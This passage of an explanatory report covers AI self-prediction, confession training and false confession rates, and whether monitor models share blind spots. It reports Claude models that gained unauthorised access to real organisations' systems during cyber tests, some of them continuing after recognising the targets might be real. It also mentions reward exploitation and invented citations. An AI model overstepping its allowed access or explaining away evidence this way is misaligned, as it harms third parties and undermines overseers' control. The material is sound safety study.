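| Another model's prediction, with the same past results | 0.28 |
| Your own behaviour, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | 0.28 |

The models' estimates were somewhat informative about how AI systems tend to behave but said almost nothing about how each model differs from other systems. Estimates from newer and larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were no better. For harmful behaviours, models also estimated their own rate at about 15 percentage points below the rate they gave for AI agents in general.

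Blandfort and Pawar found that training a model on a record of its own behaviour can improve its predictions of that behaviour, but the training also changes the behaviour, so the model partly describes how it used to act. The improvement also doesn't carry over well to other behaviour. This limits what the two earlier findings imply. A model may be able to describe a strong habit just trained into it and still predict poorly how it will act in untested situations.

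In December 2025, OpenAI published work on training models to confess misconduct, such as reward exploitation. Anyone who relies on these confessions needs to know how often models confess to things they didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four traits it hadn't been trained to have, including inventing citations and promoting itself, on 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on at most 2.5 per cent. Some of Llama's confessions may be accurate, since models sometimes invent citations without being trained to.

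The false confession rate strongly affects how far a confession can be trusted. Suppose one answer in ten involves real misconduct and the model confesses to 90 per cent of it. Cutting the false confession rate from 20 per cent to 2.5 per cent then raises the share of confessions that are true from a third to 80 per cent. A missing confession is also weak evidence of good behaviour, because a model won't confess to misconduct it doesn't recognise.

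### When a model may be wrong about its situation

An agent can monitor its actions correctly and still misjudge what they affect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company told Claude models they were in a simulation with no internet access. After a misunderstanding with the firm that supplied the test environment, the models did have access. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The six runs affected three organisations.

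Anthropic used the written reasoning of three models to judge whether they had noticed that the systems they were acting on were real. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but never stopped for that reason, and in two of them it decided that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that it might be on the real internet, and noted that its plan would then be unacceptable. It dismissed this possibility partly because the systems showed the date as 2026, which it took as proof that someone had staged the environment. It never reconsidered, even when later events should have made it doubt that conclusion. An unreleased research model also assumed for most of its run that everything was simulated, but stopped when it found evidence that its target was real.

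In the terms used for the robot, Opus 4.7 detected the anomaly but did not respond properly, while Mythos 5 made a wrong diagnosis. A model's training data always end before people use the model, so a date later than the data is normal. Mythos 5 seems to have treated a gap in its own knowledge as evidence about the world.

The instructions made that mistake easier. Practice environments often look realistic, so one realistic detail is only weak evidence that a situation is real, but several independent details can together be strong evidence. Suppose a model starts 99 per cent sure that it is in a simulation, and each clue is five times as likely in the real world. It should be 95 per cent sure after one clue, 80 per cent after two, and only 44 per cent after three. If it explains each clue away and returns to 99 per cent before considering the next, it will never fall below 95 per cent.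 The robot makes the same mistake when it judges each late trip separately.

Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from the three incidents because they were not a controlled comparison. The newest model behaved best, but it saw different evidence from the other models. Written reasoning is also a form of self-report, so a model may have noticed more, or less, than it wrote.

### Monitors that make the same mistakes

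A common remedy is to have a second model check the first. If the second is a copy, it learned from the same data and probably has the same gaps. A copy of Mythos 5 might well have also concluded that the date proved the environment was staged. Kennedy's monitors had this weakness when they learned from the same protected runs.

Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect. When Kaddour and colleagues asked GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to predict success before the work began, all three agreed on 87 of the 100 tasks. Just 13 per cent of those agreements were correct, so the models were wrong together on about 76 tasks. When asked to look for bugs in the finished work, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks, and 38 per cent of those agreements were correct. The extra disagreements gave a person some idea of which tasks to check.

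Combining JEV and GPT-6 worked because they made more of their mistakes on different items. A designer can check whether this is true of two models by comparing their errors on tasks with known answers. A new kind of task has no known answers yet, and the models may agree on it only because they learned the same thing. The designer then needs evidence that neither model produced, such as the result of running a program or a recipient's message that a parcel has arrived.
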